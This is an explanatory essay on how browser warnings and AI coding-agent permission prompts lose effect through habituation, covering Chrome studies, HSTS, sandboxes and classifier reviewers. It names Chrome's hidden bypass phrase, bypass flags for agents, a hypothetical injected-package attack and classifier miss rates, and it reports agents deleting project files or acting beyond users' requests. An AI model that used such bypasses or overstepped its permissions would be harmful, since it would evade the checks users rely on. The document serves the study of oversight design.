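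Technical skill didn't make people more likely to heed warnings. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 35% of phishing warnings and Windows users 9%. Linux users face less risk from malware, but Linux doesn't stop them from typing a password into a fake website. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more confident in their computers' security, more curious about blocked sites or more likely to find warnings patronizing.

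### Why Chrome's certificate warning did so badly

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt doubted that this was because Chrome required one click and Firefox three, since 84% of people who made the first two clicks in Firefox also made the third. Most people had probably made up their minds before they started clicking. Chrome users also bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one.

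Firefox's warning also looked different from Chrome's. It had a picture of a policeman and called the connection "untrusted". *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014) tested imagery, extra steps and style with six experimental warnings in Chrome. According to Felt and colleagues, design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference in adherence between the browsers, and adherence in Chrome rose to 44% when Google briefly used a version of Firefox's warning.

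Some of the gap came from which warnings the researchers counted. Chrome had removed the override on some important websites, including Google's own and PayPal, so users couldn't bypass 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. The click-through rates exclude these warnings. If Chrome users would have turned back from all of them anyway, the exclusion could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also stored exceptions permanently by default, while Chrome kept showing the warning to people who regularly visited a misconfigured site.

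### Making the safe choice stand out

Google then designed the Chrome 37 warning, with its blue button and hidden grey link. Felt and colleagues tested it in the summer of 2014 by randomly giving users of pre-release Chrome one of four warnings. Each version appeared more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
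| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text made almost no difference on its own, although Google had written it to be shorter and easier to understand. Nearly all of the improvement came from the design. When Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%.

The redesign didn't improve people's understanding of the danger much. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen if someone ignored the error while checking email. Respondents could answer that the computer might get malware or, correctly, that a hacker might read the email. With the new text, 49% chose the correct answer, compared with 38% with the old. Random guessing would give 50%. The redesign seems to have worked mainly by steering people toward the safe button, which protects them only when the designer has highlighted the right one. Cookie notices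 use the same technique to get people to accept.

Adherence was still 61% about four months later, so the effect wasn't just due to novelty. However, most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so a typical person had seen only a few by then. The students in the app-store experiment, by contrast, saw about 71 warnings in three weeks. Chrome's results show that a rare, bypassable warning can keep working, but they don't show how well it would work if it appeared every day.

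### Remembering the user's decision

Google next made Chrome repeat the same warning less often. Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to override a warning before showing it again for that site. The regret rate is how often people later heeded a warning they had overridden.

| Chrome remembers an override for | Adherence | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
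| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Weinberger and Felt hoped that fewer repeat warnings would make people trust the remaining ones more. The experiment shows that Chrome can spare people many pointless warnings, but not that they pay more attention to the rest, because the figures would look much the same if nobody had changed their behaviour. Suppose a third of warnings under the session rule were repeats, and people heeded 16% of those and 75% of first-time warnings. Overall adherence would be 55%. If Chrome then stopped showing the repeats, adherence would rise to 75%, because only the first-time warnings would be left. These numbers are close to the first and last rows of the table.

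Remembering overrides for longer also makes mistakes more harmful, because someone who overrides a warning during a real attack gets no further warning about that certificate until the exception expires. Google chose one week as a compromise. As a precaution, Chrome also deletes the exception if it later finds a valid certificate for the site. So if someone overrides a warning on a café's compromised Wi-Fi and then visits the same site safely at home, Chrome will warn them again the next time they visit it on the café's Wi-Fi.

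After Google introduced the one-week rule in September 2015, users adhered to 72% of 9.3 million warnings. The click-through rate was therefore 28%, down from 70% in 2013, which appears to be the newest published figure for Chrome as a whole. Some of the drop came from counting fewer repeats, but behaviour also changed substantially in the randomized test of the redesign. Users could still override most certificate warnings throughout this period, so allowing overrides doesn't inevitably make people comply less over time.

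In the storage experiment, users under the old session rule heeded 56% of warnings, down from the 61% Felt and colleagues had recorded after the redesign. People may have been getting used to the new warning, but the difference could also be because the two studies drew on different groups of users.

### Fixing the causes of false alarms

Most of the remaining warnings were still false alarms. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) analysed 361 million error reports that Chrome users had volunteered over a year. Software could identify a cause for almost two thirds of the errors, and website owners were responsible for only about half of those. The rest came from users' devices or from networks, for example when a hotel's Wi-Fi login page intercepted the connection.

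A few causes produced a large share of the warnings. On Windows, a third of reports came from computers whose clocks were wrong, which made valid certificates look expired or not yet valid. On Android, 36% of reports were caused by websites that had left out an intermediate certificate, which connects a site's certificate to an authority the browser trusts. Chrome could usually download the missing certificate on other systems, but not on Android.

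Google changed Chrome for Android to fetch these certificates, and the problem's share of Android errors fell to 3% by August 2017. Chrome also began recognising more Wi-Fi login pages and redirecting people when a certificate covered only one of `example.com` and `www.example.com`. When a device's clock was wrong, Chrome showed a message asking the user to correct it. Acer and colleagues expected the four changes to replace about 25% of certificate warnings. Removing a quarter of the false alarms makes each remaining warning about a third more likely to be correct, but the researchers didn't measure whether people then heeded more of them.

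Browser makers can't fix every cause of these warnings. Governments ran 65 of the 100 websites whose own errors triggered the most warnings. Acer and colleagues worry that this "trains users to click through warnings" on important sites such as tax payment portals. That is plausible, but they didn't follow the same users to other sites to test it. They contacted three governments, and the United States fixed several dozen sites. Some site owners don't plan to fix anything. In an earlier survey that Acer and colleagues cite, two thirds of 755 web developers with certificate errors said they had set up the faulty certificate on purpose, for example on a test server or a site not meant for the public.

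### What people say when they click

In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users to explain their responses to real warnings as they were responding. Their reasons varied with the situation. Unlike some older research, the study found no single dominant problem, such as habituation, that kept people from making good decisions.

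This is good evidence against the idea that most people click through warnings automatically, but weaker evidence that habituation doesn't matter. People who clicked automatically may not know why and may give a sensible reason when asked. People in a hurry may also be more likely to skip the survey.

Browsing histories support the same conclusion without relying on users' explanations. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about websites they had never visited, but reacted less predictably when they already knew the site. The warning looks the same in both cases, so habituation to its appearance can't easily explain the difference. People probably trusted the site's reputation over the browser's warning, which can be a mistake because attackers can plant malware on reputable websites.

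### Removing the override with HSTS

Website owners can remove the override with HSTS, an instruction that the site sends over a secure connection. For example, `Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000` applies for one year, given in seconds. During that time, the browser also changes any unencrypted address for the site into an encrypted one.

This leaves the first visit unprotected, because the browser hasn't received the instruction yet. An attacker who intercepts that visit can block the instruction. Browser makers protect the first visit to some sites by including those sites in a list that comes with the browser.

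Critics of warnings that can't be bypassed argue that people who are blocked may do something worse. They can open another browser that has no record of the site's HSTS instruction, or turn off certificate checks altogether, whereas an ordinary override would have limited the exception to one site. Unless the site uses HSTS, which blocks unencrypted connections in the same browser, they can also try the unencrypted version of the page. There, anyone intercepting the connection can read what they type, and they may not see a full-page warning.

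Whether a block protects more people than a bypassable warning depends on how many find another way to reach the site. If 28% of people would override a warning during a real attack, a block protects more people unless over 28% work around it. If the workaround is twice as harmful as the override, for instance because it also exposes other accounts, the threshold falls to 14%. When the alarm is false, the block protects nobody and keeps people from a site they could have used safely.

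Nobody seems to have measured the share of people who get around a warning in another way, such as by switching browsers. Some participants in the *Crying Wolf* experiment asked to switch because they found Firefox 3's warning too hard to get past, even though it had an override. After Chrome's redesign, Felt and colleagues monitored Google's help pages and saw no complaints from people who couldn't find the override link. But people who switched browsers would have had little reason to complain, and the researchers admit they couldn't count them directly.

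Google's message about wrong clocks shows that a block can work well when users can fix the cause. It has no override, because an attacker could otherwise try to trigger it in place of the more alarming certificate warning. People corrected their clocks before leaving the page in 53% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary warning. The comparison wasn't randomized, and Chrome showed the special message only when it detected a wrong clock, so those clocks may have been further off. But the difference is so large that the instructions very likely helped. Users have no similar fix when the fault is on the site's side, such as a bank's expired certificate.

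A browser can also let people continue past a warning while still blocking some of the dangerous content. In *Intent to implement* (2016), Google engineer Engedy wrote that many users were continuing past warnings about deceptive content embedded in websites. Google planned to keep the warning and its override but block some of that content even after users clicked through.

### Chrome's hidden phrase

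Chrome's hidden keyword lets people bypass even an HSTS error. Security researcher Scott Helme traces its history in *Bypassing HSTS or HPKP in Chrome is a badidea* (HPKP was a related standard that Chrome has since dropped). Google added the feature in August 2014, with "danger" as the keyword. People soon began recommending it in online forums as a way to get rid of annoying warnings.

In November 2015, Felt's *Change the interstitial bypass keyword* replaced Chrome's bypass keyword with "badidea". Helme reports that someone filed a bug report shortly afterwards because the bypass had stopped working. Lawrence (2017), under the same title, changed the keyword to "thisisnotsafe", which took effect on 3 January 2018. A week later, Lawrence changed it again, to "thisisunsafe". This time the phrase appeared in Chrome's public source code only in a simple encoding, which anyone can reverse with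 one command. A comment beside it warns developers that other ways of testing a site are safer.

Chrome's bypass phrase was still the same in 2025, according to hackers.pub's *Chrome's SSL Bypass Cheatcode*. Google had changed it after about 15 months, after another 26 months, and again a week later, then left it alone for at least seven years. The earlier changes could only have hindered use of the bypass temporarily, since a new phrase spreads as easily as an old one.

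Helme thinks Google should remove the feature. Supporters say developers need it for test servers and that expert users should have the final say over their own browsers. Helme replies that developers can use a separate test domain, issue certificates from their own private authority or start Chrome with a flag that accepts only specified certificates. These alternatives take more work, but someone following a tip on social media would find them harder to misuse.

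### A new warning for unencrypted sites

Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome would next add a warning. From October 2026, it would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public website without encryption. Google thinks encryption is now common enough that this won't overwhelm people. The encrypted share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

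Google first tried the new default on a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week about an unencrypted site, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome won't repeat the warning for a site that someone visits regularly, much as it remembers an override for a bad certificate. But three a week would be about 13 a month, compared with the one certificate warning a month that was typical in 2015.

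Most of these warnings will probably appear for sites that nobody is attacking, and users can dismiss them by pressing "Continue to site". If habituation carries over between similar safeguards, people who see many of these warnings should become less likely to heed certificate warnings. Google could check this by comparing users who had the new default with users who didn't. The announcement gives the number of warnings people saw, but not how often they clicked through them or whether they treated other warnings differently.

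## Permission prompts and bypass flags in AI coding agents

AI coding agents interrupt far more often than Chrome, which would show most people only a few warnings a week even with its new default. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that they had to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. If frequent prompts that are easy to bypass make people careless, the effect should be easy to find among developers who use these agents.

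### How an agent asks for permission

A developer types a task for a coding agent, and the model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command. The program around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a session. In Claude Code's Manual mode, most actions other than reading files need the developer's approval first.

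The developer can approve or deny a single command, or turn off prompts for similar commands. Turning them off creates an allow-rule, which lists commands the program may run without a prompt. Developers can also write allow-rules by hand in a settings file, along with deny-rules that block a command in every mode.

Other options remove whole groups of prompts. One mode approves file edits and simple file commands, including deletions, inside the project folder. Bypass mode, which the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag turns on, approves nearly everything. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program applies the mode before it checks any allow-rules. A short list of allowed commands therefore has no effect in bypass mode, and a developer who wants to keep some limits has to write deny-rules.

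Allow-rules can easily permit more than they seem to. For example, the rule `Bash(python:*)` covers any command that starts with `python`. Since a Python program can delete files, read passwords or start any other program, the rule permits almost everything.

Narrow rules, by contrast, seldom apply again, because agents rarely write the same command twice. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex wrapped the edit in a longer script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file. A rule for the exact script would have been safer, but it would probably never have matched another command.

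*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenCode, an open-source agent, uses a list of about 130 command patterns to set how broadly a user's approval applies. If a user always allows one `git commit` command, OpenCode creates a rule that covers all `git commit` commands but not other `git` commands.

### How often developers take the exits

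When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude Code would stop using Manual mode by default, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people read plans but click through prompts.

The gap shows that users are willing to say no. But people have many reasons to want a different plan, and rejecting one is the normal way to revise it. In Anthropic's program, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and then explains what to change. By contrast, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all permission prompts.

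Anthropic reported in an earlier post that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or that Anthropic measured a different group of users.

Saved rules are stronger evidence, because they remove the prompt no matter how attentive the user is. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. If these percentages all refer to the same group of users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

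62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that "a sizable minority" let Codex run every command that began with `python` without its usual restrictions. Someone had set Codex to always allow a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

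These figures don't measure harm. Bypass mode is reasonable in a disposable virtual machine, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions ran in one. The 62% also includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command. Because the figures don't track individuals over time, they can't show whether people start with saved rules and then move on to bypass mode.

Permission prompts in AI coding agents can lose much of their protective value even when users pay as much attention to them as before. A rule that a user writes carefully still applies later, when the user is being careless. Attackers have also used malware to start an agent already on the victim's computer with bypass flags.

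### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic measured attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, planting one clearly dangerous command among the prompts in each coding session. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Anthropic compared their answers with those of its classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in the new default mode.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published counts also include the number that both stopped.

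| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers added so little because they caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

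Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect if they were getting used to the prompts.

However, the decline accounts for only about 4% of the misses. If all testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and missed about 874 instead of 910. Even among testers who had already seen 50 prompts, the decline accounts for about one miss in eight.

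The size of the decline is also uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may already have differed from the others, for example by working faster and reading less.

Most of the failure therefore needs another explanation. The testers may already have had a habit of dismissing dialogs, or they may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic's report doesn't list the commands or say whether testers could identify them as dangerous when asked.

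The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. In the experiment by Busse and colleagues, the error rate was 12 to 14 percentage points lower among people who could lose a bonus. An improvement of that size would roughly double the testers' success rate, to about 27%, still far below the classifier's 89%. A developer whose own company's database is at risk might improve more than someone with 50 cents at stake, but nobody has tested this.

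The testers did notice some of the danger. Early in a session, they denied 17% of dangerous prompts, while Claude Code users deny about 3% of ordinary ones. After 50 prompts, the testers denied only 5% of dangerous prompts. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from other people working on real projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers denied safe commands, so we can't judge how well they distinguished safe commands from dangerous ones.

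Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it makes the classifier and published the experiment while announcing the classifier as the default. That interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but the choice of commands affects the result, and clearly dangerous commands suit a classifier with a written list of things to block.

People can review an agent's actions much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's requests. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked these overreaching actions 59.6% of the time and approved 94.1% of the actions that the task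 required.

Yan's participants had several advantages over the testers. Their only job was to supervise, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had good reason to stay alert. The actions were also much milder than the commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. But Yan's result suggests that the way coding agents ask for permission contributed a lot to the testers' poor performance.

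### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee had been concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking similar.

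Some of the decline in attention is learning rather than habituation. About 32% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Deadlines can also reduce oversight. One developer described having three hours to deliver something and not reading any of the agent's work.

About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had done this, they should have noticed a dangerous command. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, or they may overestimate how careful they are.

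In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a later survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The share who often approved at least one type without close review was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code (61%) than among the rest (67%).

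Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often developers had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. Another possible explanation is that developers who approve carelessly run into more problems themselves.

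Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of submissions, mainly because people had answered implausibly fast. Neither survey followed developers over time, so they can't show whether using a bypass made anyone less careful with later prompts.

### When agents damage files

AI agents have caused the kind of harm that permission prompts are meant to prevent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software problems. Of the 290, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent classify all of them and reviewed its work.

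User approval was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. A few reports involved both. The researchers found model mistakes in 168 reports and failures in the program's safeguards in 218.

One user turned off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports where it is clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved files that nobody could fully restore or secrets that nobody could fully protect again.

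The reports can't show how much bypassing raises the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without prompts and ended well. Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This comparison is too weak to show that bypassing adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 different tools and people may be less likely to report damage after turning off the safeguards themselves.

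A prompt also wouldn't have prevented every case of automatic approval. The user might have approved the command anyway, especially if it looked routine.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, however the command is written. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs in a sandbox by default. The operating system typically confines the agent to the current project and blocks its network access. The agent asks for permission when it needs to go beyond those limits.

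Sandboxing removes most of the permission prompts. In a snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. The sandbox's protection also doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the prompts.

The study of damage reports found 41 in which the sandbox was too strict or too permissive for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks, such as running tests or using a graphics processor. Others let the agent delete project files or leak passwords available inside the sandbox.

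If a sandbox blocks too much, the permission prompts come back. Several agents ask to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, and repeated requests push people to turn the sandbox off. The prompt shows that the command failed but not whether it is safe, so it gives users a reason to approve it without helping them decide.

Another approach is to let the agent make changes but keep them reversible. YoloFS, a file system built by the researchers who analysed the damage reports, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files it changed and can undo the changes. A password leak can't be undone, so YoloFS can still prompt the user for permission before the agent reads a sensitive file.

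In a test of 11 tasks where an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files, Claude Code running with YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, the user had to make an average of 0.4 decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 with Claude Code alone. The user still has to review the changes at the end, and could come to accept those without reading them too.

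### A second AI model as the reviewer

In classifier review, another AI model replaces the person who approves the agent's actions. Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

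Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but hides the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approving a command. Anthropic also hides the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. A separate check scans those contents and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

The classifier works in two steps. A fast check, which leans toward blocking, flags anything doubtful. The model then reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone would have stopped 8.5%, or about 850. The second step cut that to 0.4%, or about 40. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

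When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends broad allow-rules that many users had set up to avoid permission prompts, such as the one for Python.

OpenAI's version reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as the same sandbox with a different reviewer. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

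Both companies tested their classifiers mostly on actions that were recognisably dangerous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested them on actions that were wrong for less obvious reasons. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and it tried to delete someone else's as well.

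The table shows how often classifiers missed a dangerous or unauthorised action in these tests.

| Test | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, commands from the experiment with testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Claude Code, real actions beyond the user's request (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Claude Code, made-up attempts to send out data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Codex, made-up actions beyond the user's request (Trębacz and colleagues) | not given | 9.7% |
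| Claude Code, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
| Codex, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 84 | 93% |
| Qwen Code, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 35 | 80% |

The rates come from different versions, and several of the samples are small. With 52 cases, for example, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. But the gap between the companies' results and those of Yang and colleagues is too large to be due to chance. On the vague requests, the classifiers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the actions that users had authorised. The researchers found no significant evidence that the classifiers could tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

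The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule that made the action wrong. When the researchers added those rules to the requests, the classifiers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked 2% to 3% of the authorised ones. When the requests included the rules from the start, the agents attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs.

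Human review has an advantage in that the person at the keyboard often knows whose files are involved, but this only helps if they read the prompt. Writing that knowledge down once as a rule would make use of it without relying on their attention each time.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It recommends the mode for people who would otherwise bypass the checks and for tasks where careful review isn't worth the effort.

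### Is the classifier safe enough?

Simon Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims.

The classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and how much that matters depends on how much more work people give their agents. The testers let through 86%, so an agent with the classifier would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to do the same amount of damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that doesn't mean it does nine times as much work. Teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

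The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, who can keep trying until they find something the classifier misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with made-up attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had improved it. Some of the attacks in the final test were new to Anthropic, so the improved classifier hadn't just memorised the old ones.

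Anthropic's strongest result is on prompt injection. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This was mostly due to the models rather than the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even in bypass mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so a reviewer can help a lot when the model itself is easier to fool. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

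Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could prevent. A malicious software package could include instructions for the agent to download some model files with a helper program before running the tests. The command would look ordinary, but the helper program could steal all the data it could reach. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

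Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model rated the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose the mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck about switching out of auto mode to check each action by hand when working on live systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions will have more serious accidents simply because people use them for more dangerous work.

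### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

Yan's experiment was an initial test of whether people pay more attention to the remaining actions when a classifier handles the routine ones. For 44 of the participants, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left only ten for them to decide, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who decided on all 18. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who sees hundreds.

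Another 35 participants set their own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% among the people who decided on all 18 actions and 46% among those who decided on ten.

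Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. If so, the harm would come from having the option to bypass prompts rather than from seeing them repeatedly. But these participants saw a prompt only when their own rule called for one, and Yan recruited some of them separately after random assignment had ended. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

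### What other coding agents do by default

Not all other makers have followed Anthropic. As of May 2026, OpenAI's Codex still sent its permission requests to the user unless the user chose Auto-review. The table shows the defaults that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists for six agents. The entry for Claude Code describes the old Manual mode.

| Agent | Editing files in the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
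|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Manual mode) | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | On, but can ask to run outside it |
| Cursor | Allows | On, but can ask to run outside it |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Optional |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Optional |
| OpenCode | Allows | None |

Codex and Cursor can ask about fewer actions because a sandbox contains most of the damage an agent could do. OpenCode has no sandbox or classifier, and it allows nearly everything inside the project. According to *Harness Engineering*, it asks mainly when the agent tries to leave the project folder or read a file that usually holds passwords, or when the agent repeats itself in a loop. Its users have few prompts to get tired of, but little protects their project if the agent makes a mistake. A newer version of its permission system, which exists alongside the current one, denies actions by default.

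## Human reviewers who approve more over time

A coding agent often finishes a task by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code that someone reviews before it takes effect. Like a permission prompt, the review is a safeguard with an "approve" button, but the reviewer judges finished work rather than a single command. Some people have reviewed agents' pull requests for months, so their records can show changes too slow to appear in a one-session experiment.

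### Seven months of code reviews

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of agents' pull requests in open-source projects between January and July 2025. They followed the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total. A reviewer can approve the change, ask for corrections or only comment. The table compares the first tenth of people's reviews with the last tenth. Inline comments are notes on particular lines of code.

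| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Inline comments fell by 22%. The rise in approvals is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, if we compare the first half of each person's reviews with the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% less approving, and the rest didn't change. Half of them wrote no more than about 17 reviews, so their last tenth is only a review or two. The 42.4% therefore mostly reflects the busier half.

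Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers think this was probably because requests waited in longer queues, though it could also mean that reviewers read more carefully.

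### Did the agents earn more trust?

Reviewers may have approved more because the agents improved. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more.

They argue that the fall in comments points to habituation, because reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. But the number of comments doesn't measure how closely reviewers inspect the code. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to write, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

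The approval rate also counts reviews rather than pull requests. If a reviewer comments on a change twice and approves it the third time, the approval rate is 33%. If a better agent needs only one round of comments, the rate rises to 50%, even though the reviewer is just as strict and approves every change in the end.

To find out whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' work and 37.8% of people's. Approval of agents' work rose to 41.7% by July, while approval of people's work fell to 29.1% in June. (It was 22.2% in July, but that figure comes from only 207 reviews.)

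General leniency therefore can't explain the rise. Better agents could, and so could a change in which tasks developers give them. If developers gave agents more of their easy tasks, the tasks they kept would be harder on average, so approval would rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers didn't change. Agents' pull requests didn't get shorter over the period, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since a short change can still be difficult.

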